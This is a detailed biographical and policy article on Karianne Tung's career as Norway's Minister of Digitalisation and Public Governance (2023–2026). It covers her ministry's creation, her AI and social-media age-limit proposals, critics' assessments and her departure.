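# Karianne Tung: career of the first head of Norway's digitalisation ministry

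## Education, local politics, the Storting and work in Trondheim, 2003–2023

Karianne Oldernes Tung, born on 21 January 1984, belongs to Norway's Labour Party (Arbeiderpartiet, or Ap), the social democratic party of Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre. She was Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance from 16 October 2023 to 11 September 2026, when her party colleague Torgeir Micaelsen took over the ministry, according to Digi.no's *Micaelsen tar over Digitaliseringsdepartementet*. She comes from Stadsbygd, a village across the fjord from Trondheim, the largest city in the central Norwegian region of Trøndelag. Before becoming minister, she spent her whole career in Trøndelag, apart from four years in parliament in Oslo.

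### Norway's elected bodies

Norwegians elect municipal, county and national politicians. The municipal council (*kommunestyre*) is responsible for kindergartens, schools up to the age of about sixteen, family doctors, care of the elderly, water and local planning. The county council (*fylkesting*), one level up, has fewer duties, mainly upper secondary schools, county roads, public transport and regional development. Today's Trøndelag county council has 59 members, according to Trøndelag fylkeskommune's *Fylkestinget i Trøndelag*. Most councillors at both levels serve part-time while working or studying, so it is quite ordinary for one person to sit on two councils at once.

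The Storting, Norway's parliament, has 169 members, who pass laws, approve the state budget and hold the government to account. Voters elect them from constituencies every four years, and nobody can dissolve the Storting early. Local elections also take place every four years, midway between the national ones. Ministers need not be members of the Storting, and a member who becomes a minister gives up the seat to a deputy while in office. Tung could therefore join the government in 2023, six years after leaving parliament.

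### Student and councillor

Tung won her first seat in 2003, at nineteen, on the municipal council of Rissa. Stadsbygd was then part of Rissa, which merged with Leksvik in 2018 to form Indre Fosen, so older biographies give her home as Rissa and newer ones as Indre Fosen. She stayed on the Rissa council until 2011 and sat from 2007 to 2015 on the county council of Sør-Trøndelag, the county around Trondheim that is now part of Trøndelag. These years come from ABC Nyheter's *Fakta om Karianne Tung* (2026), a fact box that the news agency NTB compiled from the encyclopaedia Store norske leksikon and the government's website.

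Some accounts say she served six years on the county council, but 2007–2015 is eight. The six-year figure most likely comes from profiles written during the 2013 election campaign, when she had served six years. Or she may have stopped attending after she entered the Storting. Eight years is the better figure to use because it matches two full council terms, but the discrepancy remains unresolved.

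She has a bachelor's degree in political science from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), whose main campus is in Trondheim. EveryPolitician, a database that takes most of its information from Wikidata, dates her studies to 2003–2008. A Norwegian bachelor's degree normally takes three years, so either she took longer than usual or the dates are imprecise. If they are right, she was a councillor in Rissa throughout her studies and also a county councillor towards the end of them. She held both seats from 2007 to 2011. On the county council she worked mainly on education, which at that level means upper secondary schools.

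### The Storting, 2013–2017

In the 2013 election Tung stood fourth on Labour's list in Sør-Trøndelag. The official candidate list, Valg.no's *Stortingsvalget 2013* (2013), places her below the more established Trond Giske, Eva Kristin Hansen and Jorodd Asphjell. Norwegian voters choose a party list and may renumber its candidates, but a change takes effect only if more than half of the party's voters in the constituency make it. In practice the party fills its seats from the top of the list down, so Tung needed Labour to win four of the constituency's ten seats.

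Sikt, the Norwegian agency for shared research and education services, maintains a database of politicians. Its entry *Karianne Oldernes Tung* lists her as the constituency's seventh representative. The number presumably reflects the order in which seats were awarded. Under the rules of the time, officials divided each party's vote by 1.4, then by 3, 5, 7 and so on, and gave the seats one at a time to the party with the highest remaining figure. If the number does reflect that order, Labour's fourth seat was the seventh awarded.

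Tung entered parliament at the election in which Labour lost power, and she sat in opposition for her entire term. Opposition members do most of their regular work in the Storting's twelve standing committees. Before the full chamber votes on a government proposal, a committee reviews it and writes a recommendation, in which parties that disagree can set out their own positions. One member acts as rapporteur for each case and guides it through the committee.

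Tung first sat on the Standing Committee on Health and Care Services, from 17 October 2013 to 17 June 2015, according to Sikt. The committee handles hospitals and other health services, care for elderly and disabled people, public health, medicines, and alcohol and drug policy. She moved that day to the Standing Committee on Transport and Communications, where she stayed until the term ended on 30 September 2017. Her official government biography, Regjeringen.no's *Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance Karianne Oldernes Tung*, gives the same sequence.

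The transport committee deals with roads, railways, aviation, coastal shipping, post and telecommunications. Its largest case in Tung's time was the National Transport Plan for 2018–2029, the government's long-range programme for transport investment, which reached the Storting in the spring of 2017. Telecommunications is the part of the committee's work most relevant to her later career, since her responsibilities as minister included electronic communication. Her time on the committee hardly made her a digital specialist, since she had spent almost half her term on health and transport takes up most of the committee's agenda.

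She served one term in the Storting. In September 2016, a year before the election, she announced that she would not seek another because she wanted more time with her family. Valg.no's *Stortingsvalget 2017 i Sør-Trøndelag* (2017) lists sixteen Labour candidates, and Tung is not among them. The top three are the same as in 2013, and her old fourth place went to Kirsti Leirtrø from Ørland, which lies on the same peninsula as Rissa. Tung did not stand in 2021 either, as the Labour list in Trøndelag fylkeskommune's *Stortingsvalget 2021 i Sør-Trøndelag* (2021) confirms.

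### Leader of the county party

Tung stayed in politics after leaving the Storting. In 2017 she became leader of Sør-Trøndelag Labour, the party's county branch. A county branch links the party's municipal branches, runs election campaigns in its area and organises the nomination of Storting candidates.

Sikt lists Tung as leader of Labour's Sør-Trøndelag branch only in 2017. Her term was short because the county was about to merge with its northern neighbour, Nord-Trøndelag. The merger took effect on 1 January 2018 and was the first in Norway's regional reform, according to Telemarksforsking's *Nye Trøndelag. Erfaringer og lærdom fra en fylkessammenslåingsprosess* (2018). The two Labour branches also merged, and Tung became the first leader of the combined Trøndelag Labour. The Storting constituencies did not change, so Sør-Trøndelag still has its own candidate lists.

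Nye Trøndelag Arbeiderparti's *Debattnotat til kommunepartiene*, a discussion paper for the local parties, calls the new branch the biggest county branch of any party in the country. But its membership and support were falling. Labour had won 40.2 per cent in Trøndelag in the 2015 local elections; polls put it at 30.2 per cent on 5 March 2018 and 29.0 per cent that August. Part of the decline was national. Labour had lost ground in the 2017 Storting election after four years in opposition, which the paper describes as a first for the party.

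At its annual meeting on 7 and 8 April 2018, the branch decided to overhaul how it worked, aiming to listen more to its members and give them more influence. It appointed a committee to lead the effort under Trond Giske, who had headed the Storting list in 2013 and 2017. Tung was not on the committee. Her leadership ended in 2018, after a short tenure spent largely on the transition from two branches to one. The polls are weak evidence about her performance because her tenure was short and they closely tracked the party's national troubles.

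### NTNU, the city council and Trondheim Tech Port

From 2018 to 2020 Tung was a senior adviser (*seniorrådgiver*) at NTNU, where she had studied. In Norwegian public institutions this is a title for experienced administrative staff, not an academic rank.

While she was there, she returned to local politics, this time in Trondheim, where ABC Nyheter lists her as a member of the city council from 2019 to 2023. Labour's candidate list, in Trondheim kommune's *Kommunestyrevalget 2019 i Trondheim* (2019), has 73 names, and hers is the last. Norwegian parties often give the bottom places to well-known people who want to show support without seeking a seat. But personal votes count for much more in municipal elections than in national ones, and can move a familiar name far up. The list alone does not show whether Tung was a full member or a deputy who filled in for absent members. Unlike her county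 term, her council term did not overlap with her time in the Storting.

Her last job before joining the government was as chief executive of Trondheim Tech Port. Her start there is usually dated to 2020, but the local press reported a new leadership post for her in June 2021, so the exact date is uncertain.

Trondheim Tech Port describes itself as an interest organisation for "Norway's Technology Capital", meaning Trondheim. It tries to get the city's universities, companies and public bodies to work together more, because it believes this leads to new products and firms, but it does not develop technology itself. It concentrates on the ocean, health, energy and digitalisation. Much of its work is arranging events and meeting places. It also promotes the city to attract skilled people and investment, and works with the municipality on where and how to build for researchers and businesses,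 which it believes cooperate more readily when they are physically close.

Trondheim municipality was involved in the project from the start. When it announced that it was helping to set up the organisation, it described the goals as a world-class innovation district and a place for Trondheim in the global elite by 2030. These goals are promotional and hard to measure.

The board gives a fair idea of the interests behind the organisation. Trondheim Tech Port's *The Board*, an undated list of its nine members, has a chair from the energy company Equinor. Others come from:

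- NTNU and SINTEF, a large research institute based in Trondheim
- the investment firm ProVenture
- the municipality and the county authority
- Helse Midt-Norge, the state body responsible for hospitals in central Norway

An election committee proposes the candidates. The list may not match the board Tung answered to, but a mixture like this follows from the organisation's purpose.

As chief executive she ran the organisation day to day. It has no authority over the university, the hospitals or the companies it wants to bring together, so its head has to win their cooperation and speak publicly for the city's technology sector. The organisation also worked with the municipality on urban development while she was a member of the city council. Norwegian impartiality rules require councillors to withdraw from any case to which an organisation they lead is a party.

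The job was her first with digitalisation expressly in its remit, though only as one of four fields. Tung left when she joined the government in October 2023, and May Britt Hansen became her permanent successor the following March.

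## Appointment in 2023 and the separate ministry of 2024

### The reshuffle of 16 October 2023

Tung left Trondheim Tech Port to join a government in trouble. Labour had lost the September 2023 local elections to the Conservatives, its first such defeat since 1924 (Associated Press, 2023). Several leading politicians had also faced conflict-of-interest scandals. One was the foreign minister, Anniken Huitfeldt, whose husband had traded shares while she was in office, according to NewsinEnglish.no's *Støre ‘renews’ his troubled government*.

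Støre responded by changing his ministers. The King formally appoints and dismisses ministers in the Council of State, his meeting with the government, but in practice the prime minister chooses them. The changes took effect at 13:00 on 16 October, according to the Office of the Prime Minister's *Changes in the Government* (2023). Four ministers left, two changed posts and five joined, bringing the government to 20 members. Tung's post was the only new one.

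Støre governed in coalition with the rural-based Centre Party, so the two parties had to agree on who would get an extra minister. Four days before the reshuffle, the broadcaster NRK reported that Labour would get the post, and that it would be minister for digitalisation and artificial intelligence (AI). Datacenter Forum's *Norway Set to Announce New Minister for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence* repeated the report in English.

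In the Office of the Prime Minister's announcement, *Norway to establish new ministry* (2023), Støre said that some policy areas would need more attention in the years ahead. He argued that technology was affecting both daily life and society as a whole, and that its opportunities also called for knowledge, management and regulation. He said technology could help with the green transition and the ageing population, and he wanted a more efficient state. NewsinEnglish.no reported that he also wanted younger politicians in government, partly to prepare them for later roles, and Tung was 39.

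Neither Tung's title nor the official announcement mentions AI. The evidence that Støre talked about it is second-hand. *Norwegian Government Announces New Minister for Digitalisation and Governance* (Werner, 2023), a post on an AI auditing company's blog, reports that he made AI central to Tung's job. She was to improve coordination between ministries and promote the use of AI in public services. The post does not quote Støre on this, so his exact words are uncertain.

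Tung issued her first statement through Trondheim Tech Port. In Werner's English version, she called digitalisation and new technology "primarily an opportunity to make our lives better and easier". Her examples were new jobs, solutions to climate problems, and better schools, health care and elderly care. Støre had mentioned regulation, which does not appear in the lines Werner quotes from Tung.

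Tung had no seat in the Storting, and ministers do not need one. Ministers can speak in the chamber but not vote, and she answered to the Storting just as her elected colleagues did. One of those colleagues was Erling Sande of the Centre Party, who joined the government the same day as Minister of Local Government and Regional Development.

### From shared ministry to separate ministry

Tung had no ministry of her own for her first two and a half months as minister. She worked in the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development, which had two ministers during that time, her and Sande. The Office of the Prime Minister gave only "practical reasons" for the delay. Gunn Karin Gjul, a state secretary (a minister's political deputy) in the same ministry, moved to serve under Tung, according to the Norwegian Government's *Changes among the state secretaries*.

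The government had already presented its budget for 2024, with the money for Tung's fields under the local government ministry. On 10 November 2023 the finance ministry (Finansdepartementet) proposed the necessary changes in *Prop. 1 S Tillegg 2 (2023–2024)*. The departments for government services, for IT and administration policy, and for employer policy would move to the new ministry. They would take with them 201.4 million Norwegian kroner (NOK), or about 40 per cent, of the old ministry's NOK 497.6 million for running costs.

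The government proposed another NOK 50 million. Of this, 40 million was for the direct costs of setting up a separate ministry, which needs its own administration and communications staff, and 10 million was for strengthening its policy work. An equal cut in the reserve for unforeseen spending kept the overall budget balance unchanged.

The often-repeated figure of 130 employees comes from the official announcement, which gives the number transferring as "some 130". The budget document confirms the three departments but gives no headcount. Its allocation of NOK 201.4 million makes the figure plausible, since that is about NOK 1.5 million per person and had to cover rent and other fixed costs as well as pay. The 130 were ministry staff and did not include employees of subordinate agencies. The figure was an estimate from October, and the number who moved in January may have differed slightly.

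The new ministry opened on 1 January 2024. The State Administration Database's *Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance* records it as founded "by secession", meaning it split off from an existing ministry. Sikt lists Tung's second posting as starting the same day but her first as ending on 31 December 2024, which would put her in both ministries for a year. The end date is almost certainly an error for 31 December 2023. The government corrected her English title on 24 October 2023, and earlier reports call her Minister of Digitalisation and Governance.

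### Portfolio and agencies

Tung's official biography at Regjeringen.no lists most of the areas below. Data protection appears in an overview that the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance published just before it opened.

| Area | What it involves | Main agency |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and administration policy | Common rules and shared online services for public bodies, and better organisation of the state | Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir) |
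| Electronic communications | Mobile and broadband networks, including their security | Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) |
| Data protection | Rules on how companies and public bodies use personal data | Norwegian Data Protection Authority (Datatilsynet) |
| The state as employer | Pay agreements with the unions and common terms for state employees | None; the ministry does this itself |
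| State buildings | Construction and management, including the new government offices in Oslo | Statsbygg |
| County governors | Funding and running the governors' offices | The county governors |
| UN Sustainable Development Goals | Coordinating Norway's work on the 17 goals for 2030, such as ending poverty | None |

County governors (*statsforvaltere*) are state officials who represent the national government in the counties. They are separate from the elected county council on which Tung once sat. If a neighbour objects to a municipal building permit, for example, the governor's office can hear the appeal. Tung's ministry handled the governors' administration, providing offices and budgets, while other ministries decided what the governors should do in fields such as health, education and the environment.

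Digdir was the agency whose work most closely matched her title. The government created it in 2020 by combining parts of an older administration agency with Altinn, the website through which businesses and citizens send forms to public bodies. Digdir develops such shared services, coordinates projects that involve several organisations and checks that websites are accessible to people with disabilities, according to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency*. The ministry also funds Datatilsynet, an independent supervisor, but a minister cannot tell it how to decide a complaint.

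The ministry also took over the organisation that provides security and shared services to all the ministries, and the state's ownership of Norid, the company that runs the .no internet domain. It handled the royal household's budget too. From 2025 it had another agency, a joint IT organisation for the ministries, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Prop. 1 S (2024–2025)*, the ministry's budget proposal for that year.

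Digitalisation was far from the largest item in the ministry's budget, although it comes first in the ministry's name. The 2024 proposals that Finansdepartementet moved to the new ministry included about NOK 5.8 billion for state building projects, 2.4 billion for the county governors and 1.1 billion for Digdir. The sums are a poor guide to how Tung spent her time, because buildings are expensive, but they show that a good deal of her job had little to do with digital technology.

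### Earlier ministers responsible for digitalisation

Tung was the third person with digitalisation in the title, although some profiles call her Norway's first digitalisation minister. The first was Nikolai Astrup, a Conservative, whom the King appointed Minister of Digitalisation on 22 January 2019. The Office of the Prime Minister's *Changes in the Government* (2019) lists him alongside Monica Mæland, the Minister of Local Government and Modernisation. Astrup had no ministry of his own. He handled IT policy in Mæland's ministry and electronic communications in the Ministry of Transport and Communications, according to Norway Summit's *Minister of Digitalisation, Norway*.

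Nikolai Astrup held the title for a year. In January 2020 he took over Mæland's job, as the Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *Minister of Local Government and Modernisation Nikolai Astrup* shows, and digitalisation went to another Conservative, Linda Hofstad Helleland. She was Minister of Regional Development and Digitalisation until the government left office on 14 October 2021. The ministry's *Minister of Regional Development and Digitalisation Linda Hofstad Helleland* lists her responsibilities as regional policy, IT, electronic communications, data protection, and policy towards the Sami and national minorities. Like Astrup, she worked inside the local government ministry. Both had chaired the Storting's transport committee while Tung was a member.

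Støre dropped the title when he came to power in 2021, and nobody held it until he gave it to Tung in 2023. Wikipedia's *Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance* describes the post as abolished in those years. The local government ministry continued the work, so the departments responsible for it could move to the new ministry in 2024.

Ministers dealt with public-sector IT long before any had digitalisation in their title. In *Takk for innsatsen, Karianne*, an editorial in the Norwegian edition of Computerworld, Henning Meese (2026) starts with Bendik Rugaas, planning minister from 1996 to 1997, whose responsibility for the area was at least fairly explicit. He then lists Morten Andreas Meyer (2004–2005), Heidi Grande Røys (2005–2009) and, with some doubt, Rigmor Aasrud (2009–2013). The list is incomplete because Meese includes only ministers he thinks made a mark.

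IT and public administration had also shared a ministry before. Aasrud led the Ministry of Government Administration, Reform and Church Affairs, which was responsible for coordinating IT policy across sectors, according to an old text still on the Norwegian Government's *ICT policy* page.

In 2024 Tung became the first head of a separate ministry with digitalisation in its name. Earlier ministers had held nearly all of its responsibilities. In 2020 and 2021 Helleland had IT, electronic communications and data protection, while Astrup, as local government minister, had administration policy, state employees, state buildings, the county governors and the UN goals. Tung got both sets of tasks, but not Helleland's regional and minority policy or Astrup's responsibility for the municipalities. Her advantage over her predecessors was having her own budget and civil servants, rather than sharing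 a ministry run by a colleague.

The split also had a drawback. Municipalities provide most everyday public services, and much of the digitalisation that people notice happens there. Until October 2023 one minister had been responsible for both municipal finances and digitalisation. Two ministers now had to agree, because municipal finances and local administration stayed with Sande.

### Limits of the office

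In Norway each minister answers to the Storting for his or her own field, including its computer systems, so the digitalisation minister cannot give orders to an agency under another ministry. An overview of directorates in DFØ's *Direktoratenes faglige rolle* (2024) shows that such agencies run many of the most important digital services. NAV, which pays pensions and benefits, is under the labour ministry. The Brønnøysund Register Centre, which keeps the company registers, is under the trade ministry, and the Tax Administration is under the finance ministry.

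DFØ, the agency that advises the state on management and finances, is mainly a finance ministry body, though Tung's ministry gave it some money and assignments. The commentator Arild Haraldsen (2026), in *Karianne Tung ble ikke den digitaliseringsministeren Norge trengte*, counts it among Tung's agencies, but the Norwegian Government's *Agency Governance Department* page lists it under the finance ministry.

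Digdir, the Tax Administration, Statistics Norway and the Brønnøysund Register Centre, for example, share the work of modernising Altinn. The government proposed NOK 379.7 million for the programme for 2025, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet. About a third of that, NOK 127.9 million, was for Digdir, and more than half was for the two agencies under the finance ministry. Tung could not complete the project without other ministers, although Altinn is one of the services most closely associated with her office.

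Tung was responsible for promoting and coordinating digitalisation. Her ministry could set general requirements for the rest of the state, for instance that public bodies should normally communicate with citizens and businesses through online services. Stortinget's *Tabelloversikt over statlige pålegg, krav og føringer* lists this among the rules that apply across ministries. The ministry could also pay part of the cost of other agencies' digital projects, which gave them a reason to cooperate. But the co-financing scheme was small, with a proposed limit of NOK 180.1 million on new commitments in 2025. For anything larger, she had to persuade other ministers or win the backing of Støre and the whole government.

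These limits matter most in health. The state owns the hospitals through four regional health authorities, which answer to the health minister, Ingvild Kjerkol when Tung took office. If a hospital in Trondheim needs a new patient record system, the regional authority, Helse Midt-Norge, and its hospitals plan and pay for it. The health minister can instruct them, but the digitalisation minister has no formal say in which system they buy. The system must meet the strict privacy and security requirements of the Patient Records Act. It should also exchange information with family doctors and nursing homes, which are the responsibility of the municipalities.

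Haraldsen considers health the sector where digitalisation could do the most for society and where getting systems to work together is hardest. Mistakes there can harm patients, while in most other public systems they mainly cause administrative trouble. He concludes that health care digitalises independently of the digitalisation minister. This is right about hospital purchases and about who gives the orders, but slightly overstated, because health services use the same networks and state login service, run by Digdir, as everyone else and must follow general data protection rules. Tung had real influence over these shared systems and rules.

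## Work as minister and departure in September 2026

Because Tung could seldom give orders outside her own field, much of her work consisted of plans, targets and draft laws that others had to approve or carry out. Her two best-known proposals as minister, one on AI and one on social media, had not become law when she left.

### Main policies, 2024–2026

The government presented its national digitalisation strategy in the autumn of 2024, and the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (2024) published the English version on 4 November. Støre and Tung signed the foreword to the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *The Digital Norway of the Future*, which aims to make Norway the most digitalised country in the world by 2030. It contains more than a dozen measurable goals, including these:

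| Measure | Level in the strategy | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's rank in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for public sector digitalisation | 4th | 1st |
| Access to broadband of at least 1 Gbit/s | 95.1% | Everyone |
| Government agencies using AI | 43% | All |
| Private companies using data from the public sector | 42% | 60% |
| People with basic digital skills | 86% | 95% |

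The strategy has been government policy since its publication, but it is not a law. The ministry admitted in it that progress on the previous public sector strategy, for 2019–2025, had been too slow.

One bill from Tung's ministry did get through the Storting. It deals with the sharing of public data, such as registers and statistics that companies and researchers can reuse. According to the committee report, Stortinget's *Innst. 387 L (2025–2026)*, it brings two sets of EU rules into Norwegian law and on some points goes beyond their minimum requirements. The Storting passed it on 10 June 2026, according to Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 83 (2025–2026)* (2026). That was the first of two votes, and the second is normally a formality. An act also needs royal assent and a starting date before it applies.

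Tung's best-known target, that 80 per cent of the public sector should use AI by 2025, predates the strategy. She was stating it by April 2024. *The AI opportunity for eGovernment in Norway* (2025), a Google-commissioned study by Implement Consulting Group, quotes her as applying it to "the entire public sector", which includes the municipalities. The strategy's goal of 100 per cent by 2030 covers only government agencies. Both targets are political ambitions without legal force.

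Whether the public sector reached 80 per cent AI use depends on the survey and on how use is defined. In a survey of state employers, 70 per cent of state bodies reported using AI in their daily work, up from 34 per cent in the autumn of 2023, according to Tu.no's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år*. The increase took about a year and a half, which puts the higher figure in the first half of 2025. The survey excludes municipalities, so it doesn't show whether the public sector as a whole reached 80 per cent.

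A better test is *IT i praksis*, a yearly survey by the consultancy Rambøll that covers both state bodies and municipalities. John Krogstie, a researcher at NTNU, analysed the 2025 answers from 273 public bodies, 188 of them municipalities, in *Bruk av kunstig intelligens (KI) i norsk offentlig sektor*. The bodies rated their use of AI on a five-point scale from "to a very small extent" to "to a very large extent". Krogstie calculated that if every answer above the lowest step counts as use, close to 100 per cent of state bodies and close to 80 per cent of municipalities used AI. By that measure, the public sector roughly met the target.

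Krogstie would start counting at the middle step, "to some extent", which gives a lower figure. Another question in the survey also suggests a lower figure, as 69 per cent of the bodies said they were still exploring or planning, 8 per cent were introducing AI and 1 per cent had it in regular operation. In the 2026 survey, the latest, Rambøll found that three in ten organisations did not use AI. This figure combines public and private organisations, so it is only a rough guide to the public sector.

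The AI bill would bring the EU's AI Act into Norwegian law. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as reading employees' emotions at work, and sets strict requirements for others, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), and needs its own legislation to apply such rules. Tung's ministry sent out a draft for comment on 30 June 2025, according to the *Høringssvar* (consultation reply) from TEK Norge, a technology industry association that supported the bill's aims. The ministry also asked whether Norway should ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, according to Universitetet i Oslo's *Høringssvar* (2025), a reply from legal researchers.

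The government wanted the law in force by late summer 2026, according to an undated online guide from Lexolve, a company with its own lawyers, but it missed that date. On 1 September 2026, Mery Zadeh of Lumenova AI wrote in a Digi.no opinion piece, *Norske bedrifter begår en farlig tankefeil om KI-loven* (2026), that Norway was still preparing the law and would adopt it in 2027. The bill was still only a proposal when Tung left on 11 September. It remained one on 9 October, when Funderud (2026) wrote in *Nye KI-regler* that the ban on reading employees' emotions would come to Norway "soon", with exceptions.

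The age limit for social media had not reached the Storting either. Under the government's plan, young people would get access from 1 January of the year they turn 16, according to Xinhua's *Norway moves forward with social media age limit for children* (2026). In August 2026, Lene Vågslid, the minister for children and families, spoke for the proposal, while Tung answered questions about enforcement. That month the European Commission and the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Norway follows EEA rules, accepted a national age limit provided that Norwegian law put no extra duties on the platforms.

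The bill would therefore only recommend age checks, without Norwegian penalties. Platforms would have to carry them out under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, once Norway and the EU had made it part of the EEA Agreement. Digi.no's *Håndheving av aldersgrense i sosiale medier gir regjeringen hodepine* (2026) reports that if Nkom thinks a platform is doing too little, it refers the case to the regulator in the country where the company is based or to the Commission. They decide whether the company has broken the rules, and the EU can, as a last resort, fine it up to 6 per cent of its annual turnover.

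Tung called this pioneering work in the EEA, because the Commission had not previously had such powers over private companies. The Centre Party, Labour's former coalition partner, objected to giving the EU that control. Its representative Maren Grøthe argued that Norway should use its freedom under the EEA Agreement, and that children would suffer while it waited for Brussels. According to *Medan me ventar på tekselskapa* (Åsnes, 2026), Tung promised that the limit would come but could not say when.

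After Tung left, the government planned to put the bill on an age limit for social media before the Storting in December, Dagen's *Lovforslag om aldersgrense for sosiale medier kommer i desember* (2026) reported on 8 October. The government also wanted to be able to include games and messaging services that may harm children, according to Digi.no's *Regjeringen* (2026).

Dependence on foreign technology companies became a larger issue towards the end of Tung's time as minister. Public bodies store data and run services on systems owned by a few American companies, which exposes them to price rises, security threats and political conflict. In the 2025–2026 session, six members of the Socialist Left Party proposed a national cloud service owned and run by the public sector. They also asked the Storting to make digital sovereignty, meaning national control over essential systems and data, an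 overall goal of the digitalisation strategy. The Storting committee reported on the proposal in *Innst. 225 S (2025–2026)*.

On 23 June 2026 the Consumer Council and two unions for engineers and other technical professionals, Tekna and Nito, gave Tung recommendations. They wanted clearer rules for buying digital services, open source code as the standard where relevant, and the ability to move data to another system. Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsministeren roper varsku om tek-gigantenes overtak* reported that Tung agreed the dependence made Norway very vulnerable to cyberattacks and to damage to data centres. She added that demanding open source code and open formats would let in new suppliers and increase competition.

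The same day, the government announced that it would draw up a new cloud policy and a strategy for open source code. Tung wanted to spread the risk, make it easier to change supplier and give more Norwegian and European companies a chance, according to *Regjeringen varsler ny skypolitikk og strategi for åpen kildekode* (Resvoll, 2026). Nothing had yet been adopted when the government made the announcement, less than three months before she left.

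### Assessments of her record

Meese, Computerworld's editor, argued that Tung was the most visible and clearest digitalisation minister Norway has had, citing her ambitious AI goals, her questions about dependence on large technology companies and her push for the age limit. Haraldsen, writing in the same publication three days later, was far more critical but also found her clear in public debate. Nobody has measured the visibility of thirty years of ministers, so Meese's claim is a judgement, though Haraldsen's agreement about her clarity gives it some weight.

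Meese warned against treating visibility as an achievement. In his view, a well-known minister matters because important questions then get debated, but results matter more in the end. His example of the age limit is weak by that standard. Tung defended the proposal and took part in the work on the EU rules, but the government had not submitted a bill when she left, and Vågslid shared responsibility for the issue.

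The IT industry praised her too. On the day she left, someone in the industry called her "a warrior", according to Mehammer (2026), in *Høye forventninger til arvtakeren*. The praise shows that she had the sector's confidence, which was useful because she depended on cooperation. It is weaker evidence that she achieved results for the public, because IT companies gain when a minister urges every public body to use more of what they sell.

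The AI target drew early criticism from Lisa Reutter, who had studied AI in the Norwegian public sector since 2018. In April 2024 she called it so unrealistic that she almost had to laugh. She thought the government should first identify the problems and then look for solutions, and she said funding, skills and political goals were missing, according to Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsministeren får kritikk for offentlig KI-mål* (2024). The sector came closer to 80 per cent than she expected, at least on the loosest definition, but that does not settle whether the government should have started with the problems.

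Haraldsen made a similar argument after Tung's departure, writing that the target measured activity instead of results and turned AI into a goal in itself. The 2025 survey largely supports his point about measurement, since a municipality where a few employees try ChatGPT can count as a user, just like an agency that has built AI into its case handling. Tung argued that AI was a means to "better, safer and simpler services". When the state figure reached 70 per cent, she said that new technology could free up time and improve quality, though the target required neither.

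He went too far in claiming that nobody can point to concrete gains. In Krogstie's figures, 65 per cent of state bodies and 60 per cent of municipalities said that AI had helped them complete tasks faster, at least to some extent. More than half at both levels reported better quality. But only 26 per cent of state bodies and 21 per cent of municipalities reported lower costs, and 6 per cent at each level reported needing fewer staff. These are managers' own estimates, so they are better evidence that managers are satisfied than that AI has produced savings.

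Haraldsen also criticised the strategy for hardly mentioning business, although Tung presented it as the first to include the private sector. The criticism is overstated, because the strategy has an eight-page chapter on business with nine measures, including a white paper on start-ups and continued funding for two centres where companies can test new technology. Tung and the trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, also signed a policy document for the technology industry. But most of the strategy is about the public sector, and several of the nine measures only commit the government to "consider", "assess" or "continue" something.

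Haraldsen's complaint about public administration is more serious, because the new ministry was supposed to connect digitalisation with reform of the state. He wrote that such reform never became part of the strategy. The written strategy does include it, since the first main chapter is about stronger governance and coordination, and the government promised to cut bureaucracy. It is less clear whether much happened afterwards. The data-sharing act is one concrete result, but it changes access to information rather than the organisation of the state.

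According to Haraldsen, Tung dealt with none of the main obstacles that DFØ and Digdir had identified: governance, funding, cooperation and the ability to realise gains across organisations. In the surveys, the share of public bodies that called investment costs a major barrier to AI rose from 46 per cent in 2024 to 56 per cent in 2025. The share for legal problems rose from 47 to 51 per cent, while the share for poor access to data fell from 45 to 29 per cent. In 2025, 37 per cent also complained of too little guidance from central authorities, which Tung was responsible for providing.

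Funding was mostly beyond her control, and Haraldsen accepts that the role has clear limits, so "none of them" is too harsh. But the main obstacles remained when she left.

In July 2026, Åsnes (2026) reported another charge against Tung, that she acted as a cheerleader for American technology companies, in *Meir av alt, raskare*, a profile in the left-wing daily Klassekampen. He wrote that everyone agreed she was committed to the job, but asked whether she was too enthusiastic. The profile opens with her speaking at TEK Norge's first AI conference, in the basement of the old American embassy in Oslo.

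The charge has some merit. In April 2024 Tung travelled to San Francisco and Seattle with Crown Prince Haakon and a business delegation. Her strategy describes a national AI course that Microsoft Norway helped to run. In 2025, 74 per cent of public bodies used commercial models such as ChatGPT, the most common form of AI in the public sector, so in practice a target for more AI meant more customers for American companies.

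Yet she had spoken openly about the risks of dependence a month before the profile appeared, and she was working to bring the EU's rules for large platforms to Norway. *Skal han sette på bremsene?* (Viseth, 2026) described the government as trying to be both cheerleader and roadblock for big tech. That description fits the record better than either role alone, and it helps explain why Haraldsen found her signals on the subject hesitant and unclear.

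### Departure and successor

Tung left the government at the Council of State on 11 September 2026, in a reshuffle in which three ministers left, three joined and one changed ministry. NRK and the newspapers Adresseavisen, Dagens Næringsliv and Aftenposten had reported that she had asked Støre to relieve her of her post, but this was unconfirmed when Tu.no's *Flere medier* (2026) summarised the reports that morning. Støre said afterwards that she had stayed longer than they first agreed and that her family situation had set some limits (Roaldseth and Grimnes, 2026, *Støre viste frem sine nye statsråder*).

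Two weeks later, Meese wrote that outsiders did not know whether Tung had chosen to leave or Støre had wanted someone else, because governments nearly always describe such departures as voluntary. The reports and Støre's account both suggest that she and Støre agreed on her departure, and no evidence has emerged that he forced her out. Some doubt remains because the reports relied on anonymous sources and Støre had an interest in a friendly explanation.

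The other two departing ministers, Jon-Ivar Nygård and Andreas Bjelland Eriksen, went back to their seats in the Storting, where Støre wanted more experienced negotiators. Tung had not been on Labour's list for Sør-Trøndelag in 2025 and had no seat to return to. Støre said she was going back to Trondheim.

Tung's successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, had been her state secretary in 2024–2025 and then held the same position in the finance ministry. He had represented Buskerud in the Storting from 2005 to 2017. Digi.no reported that at the handover Tung told him she was glad he was taking over, and said she was proud to have built the digital foundation for Norway's further development.

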